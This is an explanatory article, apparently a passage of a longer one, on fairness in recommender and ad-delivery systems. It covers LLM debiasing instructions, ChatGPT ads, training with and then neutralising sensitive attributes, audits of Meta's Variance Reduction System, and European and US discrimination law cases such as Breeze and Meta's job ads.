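The instructions usually reduced the differences between age groups, which were large to begin with. The biggest improvement was 74 per cent, on a related measure of spread. For gender, the recommendations became less equal in seven of the nine combinations of model and instruction.

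Naming the attribute could also draw attention to it. When the prompt for news said "her" and told the models not to be biased on gender, they recommended more stories about women's achievements and women's sport. The recommendations for "him" and "them" hardly changed. The instruction might therefore cause a woman who had been reading about the economy to get news chosen based on her gender.

Rotar and colleagues measured relevance by comparing the recommended titles or categories with the jobs users had applied for and the news they had read. Most instructions made little difference to relevance. The exceptions were all with Llama, whose score for jobs fell from 0.42 to 0.34 with one instruction, and whose score for news fell from 0.61 to about 0.46 with two of them.

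This does not show what happens when the attribute matters to the answer. If someone's age is in memory and they ask which vaccinations they need, a model that obeys an instruction to ignore age will give a worse answer. Tonneau and colleagues deliberately left out such medical questions, and job and news recommendations seldom depend on age or gender in the same way. A narrower instruction, to use an attribute only when the user has stated it and the question depends on it, would avoid the most obvious harm. But the model would still have to judge when an attribute is relevant, and stereotypes could affect that judgement too.

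Neplenbroek and colleagues tried changing the model's internal state directly instead of instructing it. This worked well when they steered the model towards the gender or race that a user had stated. When they steered it towards "no information" for users who had stated neither, its answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

### What OpenAI excludes from ads

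Inferences from chat matter more once an assistant carries advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads cannot appear near sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health or politics, and advertisers do not receive users' chats or memories. But if a user has turned on ad personalisation and memory, the system may use past chats and memories to choose ads. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

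These rules control where an ad appears and what the advertiser learns. They do not bar the system from using gender, race or religion to choose an ad, and the page does not list any of the three as a sensitive topic. A user's memories could therefore affect which job ads they see, even if no advertiser reads those memories.

One of the protections also depends on inferring a sensitive attribute. To avoid showing ads to under-18s, OpenAI predicts age from signals that include when people use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss.

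OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. The news site 404 Media bought ads to check what advertisers could do. Cox (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers could target people by email address, phone number or phone identifier, as well as by what users typed. Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), adds that a list must have more than 25,000 entries before an advertiser can use it to select an audience. Advertisers can use shorter lists only to exclude people. The minimum prevents an advertiser from singling out a few individuals, but it would not by itself stop an employer from uploading a long list of men or excluding a short list of women.

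404 Media tested only the targeting options, and no published audit appears to have measured whether ChatGPT's ad delivery is skewed by gender or race. Audits of Facebook relied on the platform's reports of viewers' gender and location. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks, so an audit of ChatGPT would be harder. Researchers could perhaps get round this by uploading separate lists of men and women, each with more than 25,000 matched users, and targeting the same ad at both.

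## Does using the attribute to correct outcomes work better than hiding it?

When a sensitive attribute is hidden, a model can still use proxies for it. A company can instead use the attribute to correct the results, either by training the model to avoid using proxies for it or by checking who receives an item and adjusting the balance. Both methods have narrowed gaps that hiding the attribute left in place, but the second raised advertisers' costs when outsiders tested Meta's version.

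### Training with the attribute, then neutralising it

When a model lacks gender, any input that correlates with gender takes over some of its effect, which statisticians call omitted variable bias. A company can prevent this by including gender while the model is learning. The model f(x, s) then predicts clicks from a user's permitted inputs, x, and their group, s. When the company later scores a user, it disregards that user's own group and averages the predictions for all groups, weighted by each group's share of the population:

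score(x) = sum over groups s of [ share of s × f(x, s) ]

When a model includes gender, training sets the weight of every other input by comparing men with men and women with women. An input that only reveals gender doesn't help predict the outcome within either group, so it gets no weight.

In the earlier example, 1,000 men click on an ad 4 per cent of the time and 1,000 women 2 per cent, whatever proxies they have. Averaging over gender gives everyone the same score, 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2% = 3 per cent, so the platform picks 1,000 users at random and can expect an audience of 50 per cent men and 30 clicks. The blind model with five proxies chose 94.2 per cent men and produced 38.8 clicks. Neutralising gender therefore loses nearly nine clicks, all of which the blind model gained by inferring who was a man.

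Pope and Sydnor made an early proposal of this kind in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). They wanted to remove proxy effects from models that set prices or decide eligibility, without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning contentious inputs such as ZIP codes and credit scores.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, describe a simpler version called train-then-mask. They train the model with the attribute, then set the attribute to the same value for everyone, as if all applicants were men. Finally, they add to every score the constant that makes the decisions as accurate as possible. The constant changes how many people pass the cut-off but not their ranking.

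Ghili and colleagues also propose a test for whether a model is using proxies for gender. Suppose the full model gives one woman a 2.2 per cent chance of clicking and another a 2.0 per cent chance, but the blind model ranks the second woman higher because her browsing looks more like a man's. Under the test, reversing the order of two people of the same gender in this way is a sign of proxy use.

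The table gives their results for a simple linear model on three public datasets. The first figure is accuracy, and the second is the gap between two groups in how often the model made a positive prediction.

| Prediction (attribute) | Attribute used | Attribute left out | Trained, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (gender) | 82.5%, 17 points | 82.4%, 16 points | 82.3%, 9 points |
| Good credit (age) | 75%, 26 points | 73%, 23 points | 74%, 19 points |
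| Reoffending (race) | 76.8%, 35 points | 76.5%, 22 points | 76.6%, 20 points |

When predicting income, leaving gender out barely narrowed the gap, while masking gender after training nearly halved the gap. When predicting reoffending, leaving race out achieved most of the reduction. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the income model's loss of 0.2 points is about 3 per cent of its improvement over always predicting a low income, which would be right 75.6 per cent of the time.

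The mathematical guarantee covers only models in which the attribute does not change how the other inputs rank people. Neural networks, which many recommenders use, can break this condition. Masking gender still helped when Ghili and colleagues trained a neural network on the income data. With masking, 5.8 per cent of same-gender pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 8.3 per cent when they left gender out, and the gap in positive predictions was 10 points instead of 17.

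Averaging can also produce a score that is wrong for everyone. In the earlier example of people who read about cars, 2 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women would click on a driving job ad. If half of the population are women, averaging gives every reader a score of 6 per cent, which is three times the men's rate and three-fifths of the women's.

### What neutralising leaves in place

Neutralising removes the part of a gap that comes from group membership itself, but leaves any part that comes from inputs that predict clicks equally well within each group. In the second version of the worked example, for example, the single proxy measures interest directly, so people without the proxy click 4 per cent of the time and people with it 2 per cent, whatever their gender. The table compares four ways of choosing 1,000 people in the two versions.

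| Method | Clicks depend on gender | Clicks depend on interest |
|---|---|---|
| Leave gender out | 80% men, 36 clicks | 80% men, 40 clicks |
| Leave gender and the proxy out | 50% men, 30 clicks | 50% men, 30 clicks |
| Train with gender, then neutralise it | 50% men, 30 clicks | 80% men, 40 clicks |
| Pick the 500 best-scoring men and 500 best-scoring women | 50% men, 30 clicks | 50% men, 34 clicks |

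In the second version, the neutralised model selects the same audience as the blind one. Only the second and fourth methods balance the audience, and the fourth produces four more clicks than the second because the platform can still identify which men and women are interested. A company that wants equal numbers of men and women therefore loses less relevance by using gender than by deleting more data.

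Equal admission rates may not be the right goal. Ghili and colleagues give an invented example of a college with eight applicants. The college admits three of the four from a protected group and two of the four others, but it discriminates against the protected group by rejecting one of its members while admitting an otherwise identical applicant from the other group. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject another protected applicant or admit another from the other group, even though the protected group is the one facing discrimination. Train-then-mask would instead widen the protected group's lead.

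Neutralising corrects some biases in past records but not others. If managers marked every woman down by the same amount, the trained model links the penalty to gender, and averaging over gender removes it from the ranking. If they marked people down for career breaks, which are more common among women, the model still penalises career breaks. In Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring data, the full model used gender to compensate for the shorter experience of suitable women. Neutralising gender would discard that correction and rank applicants by experience alone, as the blind model did.

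Like Ascarza and Israeli's method, this approach needs the attribute only for the people in the training data. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest that regulators could require models that isolate the predictive power of permitted inputs, and could also require firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's system for housing ads corrects outcomes by measuring who sees an ad and adjusting its delivery. The system came out of a lawsuit, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* sets out the terms agreed in June 2022. Meta gave up Special Ad Audiences for housing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It also had until December 2022 to build a system that would reduce differences by race, ethnicity and sex between the users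 an advertiser targets and those who see the ad. If the department found the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the case would go to court.

Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System and chose to extend it to job and credit ads. The system compares two figures for each group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that Meta showed to the target audience in the past 30 days.
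- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.

The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

Suppose a job ad targets 1,000 women, who each saw 600 ads in the past month, and 1,000 men, who each saw 400. The eligible ratio is 60 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men. If 25 per cent of the ad's impressions go to women and 75 per cent to men, the variance is ½ × (35 + 35) = 35 per cent, so 35 per cent of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the eligible ratio. Meta's measure gives more weight to people who spend more time on its apps. A simple headcount would give a skew of 25 points, because women are half of the audience.

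Users state their gender, but Meta has to estimate their race. It uses a method from the American research organisation RAND that combines census data on surnames and ZIP codes. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a particular ZIP code. Someone with that surname in that ZIP code then has a 75 per cent probability of being Black. Meta assigns a person to one of four groups (Black, Hispanic, white or other) if the probability for that group is above 50 per cent. It keeps only totals for each ad.

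The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives the targets the two sides agreed on in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance for sex had to be 10 per cent or less on 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and the variance for estimated race had to be 10 per cent or less on 81.0 per cent of them. A second set of targets required variances of 5 per cent or less on 84.5 and 61.0 per cent of those ads, respectively.

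### Adjusting bids without individual data on gender or race

The system multiplies the advertiser's bid in the auction formula. In the example at the start, a job ad with a $5 bid lost to a shoe ad by 0.07 to 0.12 because the user had only a 1 per cent chance of clicking the job ad. If that user belongs to a group that has received too few of the job ad's impressions, a multiplier of 2.5 raises the job ad's total to 5 × 2.5 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.145, and it wins.

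According to Timmaraju and colleagues, the module that decides when to do this receives a user embedding and a signal of which groups the ad is under-serving, but not any individual's gender or race. Meta trains the embedding on past ad clicks, leaving out inputs that state protected attributes or derive from them.

The module learns from the total number of impressions each group receives in a batch. Suppose women have seen too little of an ad, and the module raises the bid for ten impressions. If seven go to women and three to men, its reward is 7 − 3 = 4. After many such batches, it can predict which embeddings tend to raise the reward, and it raises bids for users with those embeddings. Meta trains one module for gender and another for race. The two modules vote on each bid, and a tie leaves the bid unchanged.

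This can work only if the embedding still contains some information about gender and race. The system corrects a skew using the same leftover correlations that make blind systems discriminate. If Meta completely erased gender from its embeddings, the module could no longer identify which bids to raise.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested the system on housing ads for two weeks in 2022 or early 2023, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions. One version could only raise bids, and another could also lower them. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10 per cent.

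| Version | Gender, simulation | Gender, live test | Race, simulation | Race, live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raise and lower bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

For every 100 ads that exceeded the limit for race without the system, about 46 exceeded it with the better version. The engineers attribute the weaker live results partly to differences between real auctions and their simulator. Their paper does not report how the system affected advertisers' costs or the number of people who saw each ad. Those figures matter because lowering bids for men can reduce an ad's variance without any more women seeing it.

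### What outsiders found

Imana and colleagues measured both by running the same ad twice and declaring only one copy as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Meta may reject real housing ads that advertisers do not declare, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each combination of ad and attribute (race or gender) on three audiences, making 36 pairs. Each copy ran for a day with a budget of $20 and a target list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender.

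In all 18 pairs used to test race, the race variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. In 15 of those pairs, it fell below 5 per cent with the system. The gender tests are less informative because variance was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected ads. That could make the corrected ads look closer to the target than they were. However, the estimate is probably close, because the average was 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent white, compared with about 43 and 57 per cent among the users Meta had matched to the voter lists.

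Switching the system on also reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.82 per cent and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02 per cent. When the budget is fixed, paying more to win auctions for some users leaves less to reach others.

The loss did not always come with a gain for the under-served group. Levelling down means narrowing a gap by giving the better-served group less, without giving the other group more. For example, if an ad's reach fell from 600 Black and 300 white users to 400 and 280, the shares would be more equal, but fewer people in both groups would see it. The hair-product ad reached fewer people in both groups in four of its six tests. In a fifth, its reach fell substantially in one group without a corresponding increase in the other.

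These were small ads in one state, and the hair-product ad was chosen because its delivery was likely to be very uneven. A typical housing ad might need less correction and lose less reach. The tests lasted only a day, while Timmaraju and colleagues found that their own results took about two weeks to stabilise. Declaring an ad as housing may also trigger other changes, such as removing certain inputs from Meta's click predictions, so the Variance Reduction System may not have caused all of the lost reach.

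A further test compared the hair-product ad under different declarations:

| How the researchers declared the ad | Impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not declared as a restricted category | 60–65% |
| Job or credit ad | 55–60% |
| Housing ad | 43–44% |

For job and credit ads, the variance stayed above the 10 per cent limit that applies to housing. Meta says it also removes inputs related to protected characteristics from its models for these ads, so the remaining skew is some evidence that removing them achieves little without a strong correction. Housing probably differs from the other two categories because Meta applies the system more strictly there. Only the housing targets were binding, and Meta has not published targets for job and credit ads.

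### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined result with a single $20 ad that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group and cost less per person. This suggests that much of the extra cost comes from how Meta designed its system, not from balancing the audience itself.

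Showing an ad equally to women and men can still cost the advertiser more. In the earlier example, it costs $12 to show an ad to a thousand women and $8 to show it to a thousand men. The table shows what an advertiser could buy with $20.

| How the $20 is spent | Women reached | Men reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the cheaper group | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| $10 on each group | 833 | 1,250 | 2,083 |
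| $12 on women, $8 on men | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Imana and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. In this example, full balance reaches 500 fewer people than the cheapest option, but it reaches 1,000 women who would otherwise not have seen the ad.

Splitting a budget requires knowing the attribute of everyone in the target audience. The researchers got it from voter records, but most advertisers don't have it, and Meta bars them from targeting housing and job ads by gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the same kind of estimates it uses now. A split budget would also be easier to explain to an advertiser than a bid multiplier that Meta never reports. But the number of campaigns grows quickly with more attributes. Two genders, four racial groups and five age groups would require 40 campaigns, and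 a small budget divided 40 ways might buy too few impressions for Meta's models to learn from.

### What the targets left out

The settlement's targets count impressions, so showing an ad repeatedly to a few women can balance the count. Imana and colleagues therefore recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached.

The targets also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, and up to 19 per cent of ads may exceed the 10 per cent limit for race. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers used data on about 33,000 political ads that Meta ran in 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions. If the exempt 19 per cent were the largest ads, 78.9 per cent of all impressions would escape correction, compared with 19 per cent if the exempt ads were a random selection. This shows what the terms permit, not what Meta does,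 and housing ads may vary less in size than political ones. Separate targets for small and large ads would close this loophole.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide based on the same research, adds that the system covers only race and gender. It does not address disability, national origin, or discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. For example, if an ad's eligible audience is evenly divided among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, showing it only to equal numbers of white women and Black men would produce a variance of zero on both measures, even though no Black women would see it.

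An outside consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variances from totals that Meta supplies and runs no test ads, so it could catch an error in Meta's arithmetic more easily than one in the underlying data. It also receives no information on costs. The Justice Department lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 and updated that December.

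The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced what has happened to the system since then. If Meta has kept the system, the results for job and credit ads are a reason to check whether Meta still applies the housing standard.

### Objections to using the attribute

Correcting outcomes can mean treating similar people differently. Suppose a man and a woman are equally likely to click on a housing ad that has gone mostly to men. Meta's system may raise the bid for her and lower it for him because her browsing history resembles other women's and his resembles other men's. The government's complaint accused Meta of disparate treatment, partly for classifying users by protected characteristics. The remedy still requires Meta to classify users by sex and estimated race, though only to measure the totals.

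Defenders of correction can reply that the platform had already skewed delivery and that the adjustment offsets this skew. This reply is more convincing when the skew comes from ad prices or stereotyped predictions than when it comes from a real difference in interest. Neutralising the attribute after training largely avoids the objection, because two people with the same permitted inputs get the same score. Whether this method is legal is a separate question, as it is for Meta's approach.

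Errors in estimating users' race can hide part of a skew. Suppose half of an ad's eligible audience is Black and half is white, and the estimates are right for 80 per cent of each group. If 75 per cent of the impressions go to Black users, their estimated share is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 per cent. The measured variance is then 15 per cent instead of 25. By the same arithmetic, a measured variance of 10 per cent would mean a true variance of 16.7.

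The errors may also affect some people more than others. A Black family with a common surname in a mostly white neighbourhood may be counted as white, so the system could fail to detect that it is not showing them an ad. However, Imana and colleagues inferred race from voter records rather than from Meta's estimates, and race variance still fell in all 18 of their tests. Errors in the estimates therefore did not prevent the correction from working for Black and white voters in North Carolina, but the tests did not cover Hispanic or Asian users.

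Using the attribute also carries a risk, because a company could leak or misuse the data it holds. The methods require different amounts of data. Neutralising needs the attribute for a training sample, Meta's system needs totals by group for each ad, and splitting a budget needs a label for every person in the audience. A company with no information on an attribute cannot use any of these methods.

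Meta reduces the risk by adding noise to its totals, but the noise distorts the figures most for small groups. Meta has not disclosed how many impressions it counts at a time or how strong the privacy protection is. This makes the system harder to audit, because Meta could blame the noise for a discrepancy between its figures and an outsider's. Imana and colleagues also question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate of their race with a public formula.

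## Is a system that never sees the attribute lawful?

Leaving out a sensitive attribute usually helps a company comply with data protection law, which restricts the use of sensitive data. It helps less with discrimination law, under which a system can be unlawful because its results are unequal, even if its inputs are neutral. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and European lawyers call it indirect discrimination. Treating people differently because of the attribute is called disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in Europe. Data protection law and discrimination law can conflict, because a company with no data on race will struggle to show that its system works equally well for every race.

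### Which attributes European law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. According to guidance on algorithmic discrimination from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, the regulation in principle prevents companies from using such data as inputs to AI systems. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. Gender and age are not special categories.

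Discrimination law covers a different set of attributes. According to the guidance, EU directives do not cover age, disability, religion or sexual orientation in the sale of goods and services. National law can fill these gaps. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act, for example, covers religion and sexual orientation in services.

| Attribute | Special category of data | EU discrimination law covers jobs | EU discrimination law covers goods and services |
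|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes | No |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | Yes | No |

A platform can often use gender lawfully as an input and still be liable if women get worse results. Data about religion is restricted, but the EU directives do not cover unequal results between religious groups in shopping.

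### Ads based on sensitive data

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special categories of data, even with the user's consent. The smallest companies are exempt. The act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks of discrimination, so they have to examine their systems' results as well as the inputs.

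How far the ban reaches depends on whether sensitive data includes traits that a company could infer. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the term broadly. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that required some people to publish declarations naming their spouse or partner. The court held that a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the GDPR protects it as sensitive data. In October 2024 it held that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even though the customer might be buying it for someone else.

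The same month, the court ruled on the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's case against Meta. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. According to *Annotatie NJ 2025/111* (2025), a Dutch commentary on the case, the court held that this did not allow Meta to combine other data on his orientation, obtained from outside apps and websites, to personalise his ads.

Under these rulings, a company cannot avoid the restrictions by deleting a field called "religion" and keeping an interest segment that reveals it. It is less clear whether the rulings cover a user embedding that merely correlates with religion. In the Lithuanian and pharmacy cases, one short deduction revealed the trait, whereas Kosinski and colleagues needed many Likes of popular pages. If weak correlations were enough, almost any record of online behaviour could count as sensitive data, and most personalised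 advertising would be illegal.

### Breeze, an app with no data on ethnicity

In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered an algorithm that had no data on ethnicity. The dating app Breeze had asked for advice because it suspected the algorithm, its own, of discriminating against dark-skinned users. The Institute's decisions resemble court judgments but are only advisory. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses the decision.

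Breeze shows each user only a few profiles a day, favouring those with the highest estimated chance of a match. Its algorithm uses profile texts and past likes. It cannot access photos, and Breeze does not ask users about their ethnicity. However, most users are light-skinned, and Breeze believed that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity.

An invented example shows how this could put a minority at a disadvantage. Suppose 90 per cent of users are light-skinned and the rest are dark-skinned, and people like 20 per cent of the profiles from their own group and 10 per cent of those from the other. Then 19 per cent of the people who see a light-skinned user's profile will like it (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10), compared with 11 per cent for a dark-skinned user's profile (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20). An algorithm that favours popular profiles will show dark-skinned users less often, which lowers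 their chances further.

The Institute reasoned as follows:

1. Users may choose whom to date by ethnicity, but Breeze sells a service and may not discriminate in access to it. If the app works sufficiently worse for dark-skinned users, they have less access.
2. Breeze did not discriminate directly, because the algorithm had no data indicating ethnicity.
3. It did discriminate indirectly, because an apparently neutral algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often.
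4. Breeze had offered no justification for this, so it had to remove the effect.
5. Raising dark-skinned users' match scores for this purpose would not be positive discrimination, because it would make their position more equal, not privileged.

Keeping ethnicity out of the algorithm therefore made the discrimination indirect rather than direct, but did not make the results acceptable. The difference matters because a company can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and its method is appropriate and necessary. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have passed this test. Finding matches is plausibly a legitimate aim, and the algorithm probably does it better than chance. The hardest question would be whether another workable algorithm would harm dark-skinned users less.

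The Institute did not decide whether the algorithm was illegal, because Breeze had not asked it to. It also accepted Breeze's account without testing it statistically, so the case is better evidence of how the law applies to systems that never see the attribute than of how Breeze treated its users.

In 2020, an Italian court ruled that a blind algorithm used by the delivery company Deliveroo was indirectly discriminatory. The algorithm ranked riders partly by whether they turned up for booked shifts, without considering why they had missed one. It therefore treated a rider who was ill or on strike like one who simply failed to appear.

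### Meta's job ads in the Netherlands and France

The Institute issued its decision on Meta on 18 February 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann. It relied on Global Witness's tests, in which job ads without gender targeting reached mostly men or mostly women. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, sets out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*.

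As with Breeze, the Institute first classified the business, in this case offering job ads on Facebook, as a service. It then held that the tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect gender discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute added that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm reinforced stereotypes and to neutralise the effect.

A company that does not measure its results is poorly placed to rebut the presumption. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a case from October 2023 in which a student alleged that exam software had failed to recognise her face because she was dark-skinned. The university won by proving that the software had not disadvantaged her compared with light-skinned students. A company with no data on group membership could not prove this.

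However, Meta's delivery system probably had access to gender data. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026 that Meta admitted at the hearing to using age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which ads (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*).

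The decision therefore shows that removing gender from advertisers' options is not enough. It does not directly address platforms that have also removed gender from delivery, and Breeze is the better precedent for those. But because the presumption was based on the results, a platform with no gender input would probably still have to explain a similar skew.

Dotto reports that Meta's public defence still focused on its limits on targeting. The company said these applied in more than 40 European countries and territories, including France and the Netherlands. According to Anadolu Ajansı, Meta argued in the Dutch proceedings that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The Institute did not find age discrimination, although the complainants said some age groups had seen the ads more than others.

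On 10 October 2025, France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found that Meta's system for delivering job ads treated users differently because of their gender and was a form of indirect discrimination. The complainants were Global Witness and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). The watchdog gave Meta three months to fix the problem, but Meta rejected the ruling in early November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Neither the Dutch nor the French decision appears to have led Meta to announce a change in how it delivers job ads in Europe.

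If a European court considered whether the skew was necessary, Meta would find it difficult to argue that no less discriminatory method exists, because it chose to apply its Variance Reduction System to job ads in the United States. Meta could reply that the system makes ads more expensive and left much of the skew in job ads in place.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company that has to monitor its results by gender can use what users state in their profiles. Monitoring by ethnicity is harder in Europe, because ethnicity is a special category of personal data. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems ("providers"), allowing them to process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

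An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that both can also be sources of harmful bias. Breeze's dating algorithm would probably not count as high-risk, so the company could have a legal basis for checking its results by ethnicity.

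DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendment, lists the conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose.
- The company limits re-use, secures the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls who can access it.
- No other party receives the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
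- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Some corrections can meet these conditions more easily than others. A company could collect ethnicity from a sample of users, train a model that neutralises it, and then delete the data. Meta's system for housing ads has to estimate race continually, which is harder to reconcile with a duty to delete. The exception also creates no general obligation to look for bias.

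Job ads are a special case because the AI Act classifies systems intended to place targeted job ads as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Meta might argue that its general delivery system is not "intended" for recruitment, even though Meta has a separate category for employment ads.

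The data protection rules could also change. A wider EU proposal on data and privacy was still going through the legislature in July 2026, according to DLA Piper.

### Disparate impact in the United States

American law on disparate impact differs by sector. In employment, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971 and Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a rule in 2013, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* recounts. In credit, the claims have rested mainly on federal regulations, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law allows them.

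The 2013 housing rule has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice has a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

Suppose a platform delivers an ad for a rental flat mostly to white users without using race. A tenant group could use an audit like Imana and colleagues' for the first step. The platform would answer that it needs to show people relevant ads. At the third step, the group could point out that splitting the budget by race and gender usually reached more people in every group than Meta's own correction did, at a lower cost per person. That comparison would help but not settle the matter, because the researchers didn't measure whether people clicked on the ads.

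The first step can be difficult too. In 2015 the Supreme Court said that the person suing must identify the policy that causes a statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists. Outsiders can measure who sees an ad, but they rarely know which part of the delivery system causes the gap.

### The 2019 proposal to protect blind models

In August 2019, HUD proposed a defence specifically for algorithms. It would have let a defendant defeat a claim by listing the main inputs to its model and showing that none of them was a substitute or close proxy for a protected attribute, and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. Two other versions of the defence covered models supplied by a recognised third party and models that a neutral expert had reviewed.

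The first version would have come close to making fairness through unawareness a legal defence. It excluded close proxies as well as the protected field, but it encouraged courts to examine inputs one at a time, which would miss most redundant encoding. In the earlier example, the colour and size of a car would both have passed because each was unrelated to gender, even though together they identified it perfectly. A model with hundreds of weak proxies could also pass.

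HUD dropped the defence from its final rule in 2020, though the rule still made claims harder to bring. A federal court blocked the rule before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 test in 2023.

### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The main steps since then have been:

- **September 2025:** HUD said it would prioritise claims of intentional discrimination. The federal employment commission told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact.
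- **November 2025:** the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit regulations.
- **December 2025:** the Justice Department removed it from rules for organisations that receive federal funds, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.
- **January 2026:** HUD proposed repealing its housing rule and leaving the standard to the courts.

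The housing repeal was still a proposal in late April 2026, when Lehman (2026) analysed it in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. It would remove HUD's three-step test but leave the Fair Housing Act and the Supreme Court's reading of it in place. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, therefore advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

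Private lawsuits and state laws now matter more. A company whose system never sees the attribute faces less risk from federal agencies than it did in 2022, but tenants and workers can still sue, and a later administration could resume enforcement.

### Cases against Meta

A platform whose tools don't use age or gender could more easily defend itself against a claim like the one Samantha Liapes brought against Facebook in California. She alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and gender. The California law she relied on requires intentional discrimination, and she claimed that Facebook's tools used both attributes directly. In 2023 a state appeals court allowed the case to proceed, rejecting Facebook's argument that a federal law protected it from liability for other people's content.

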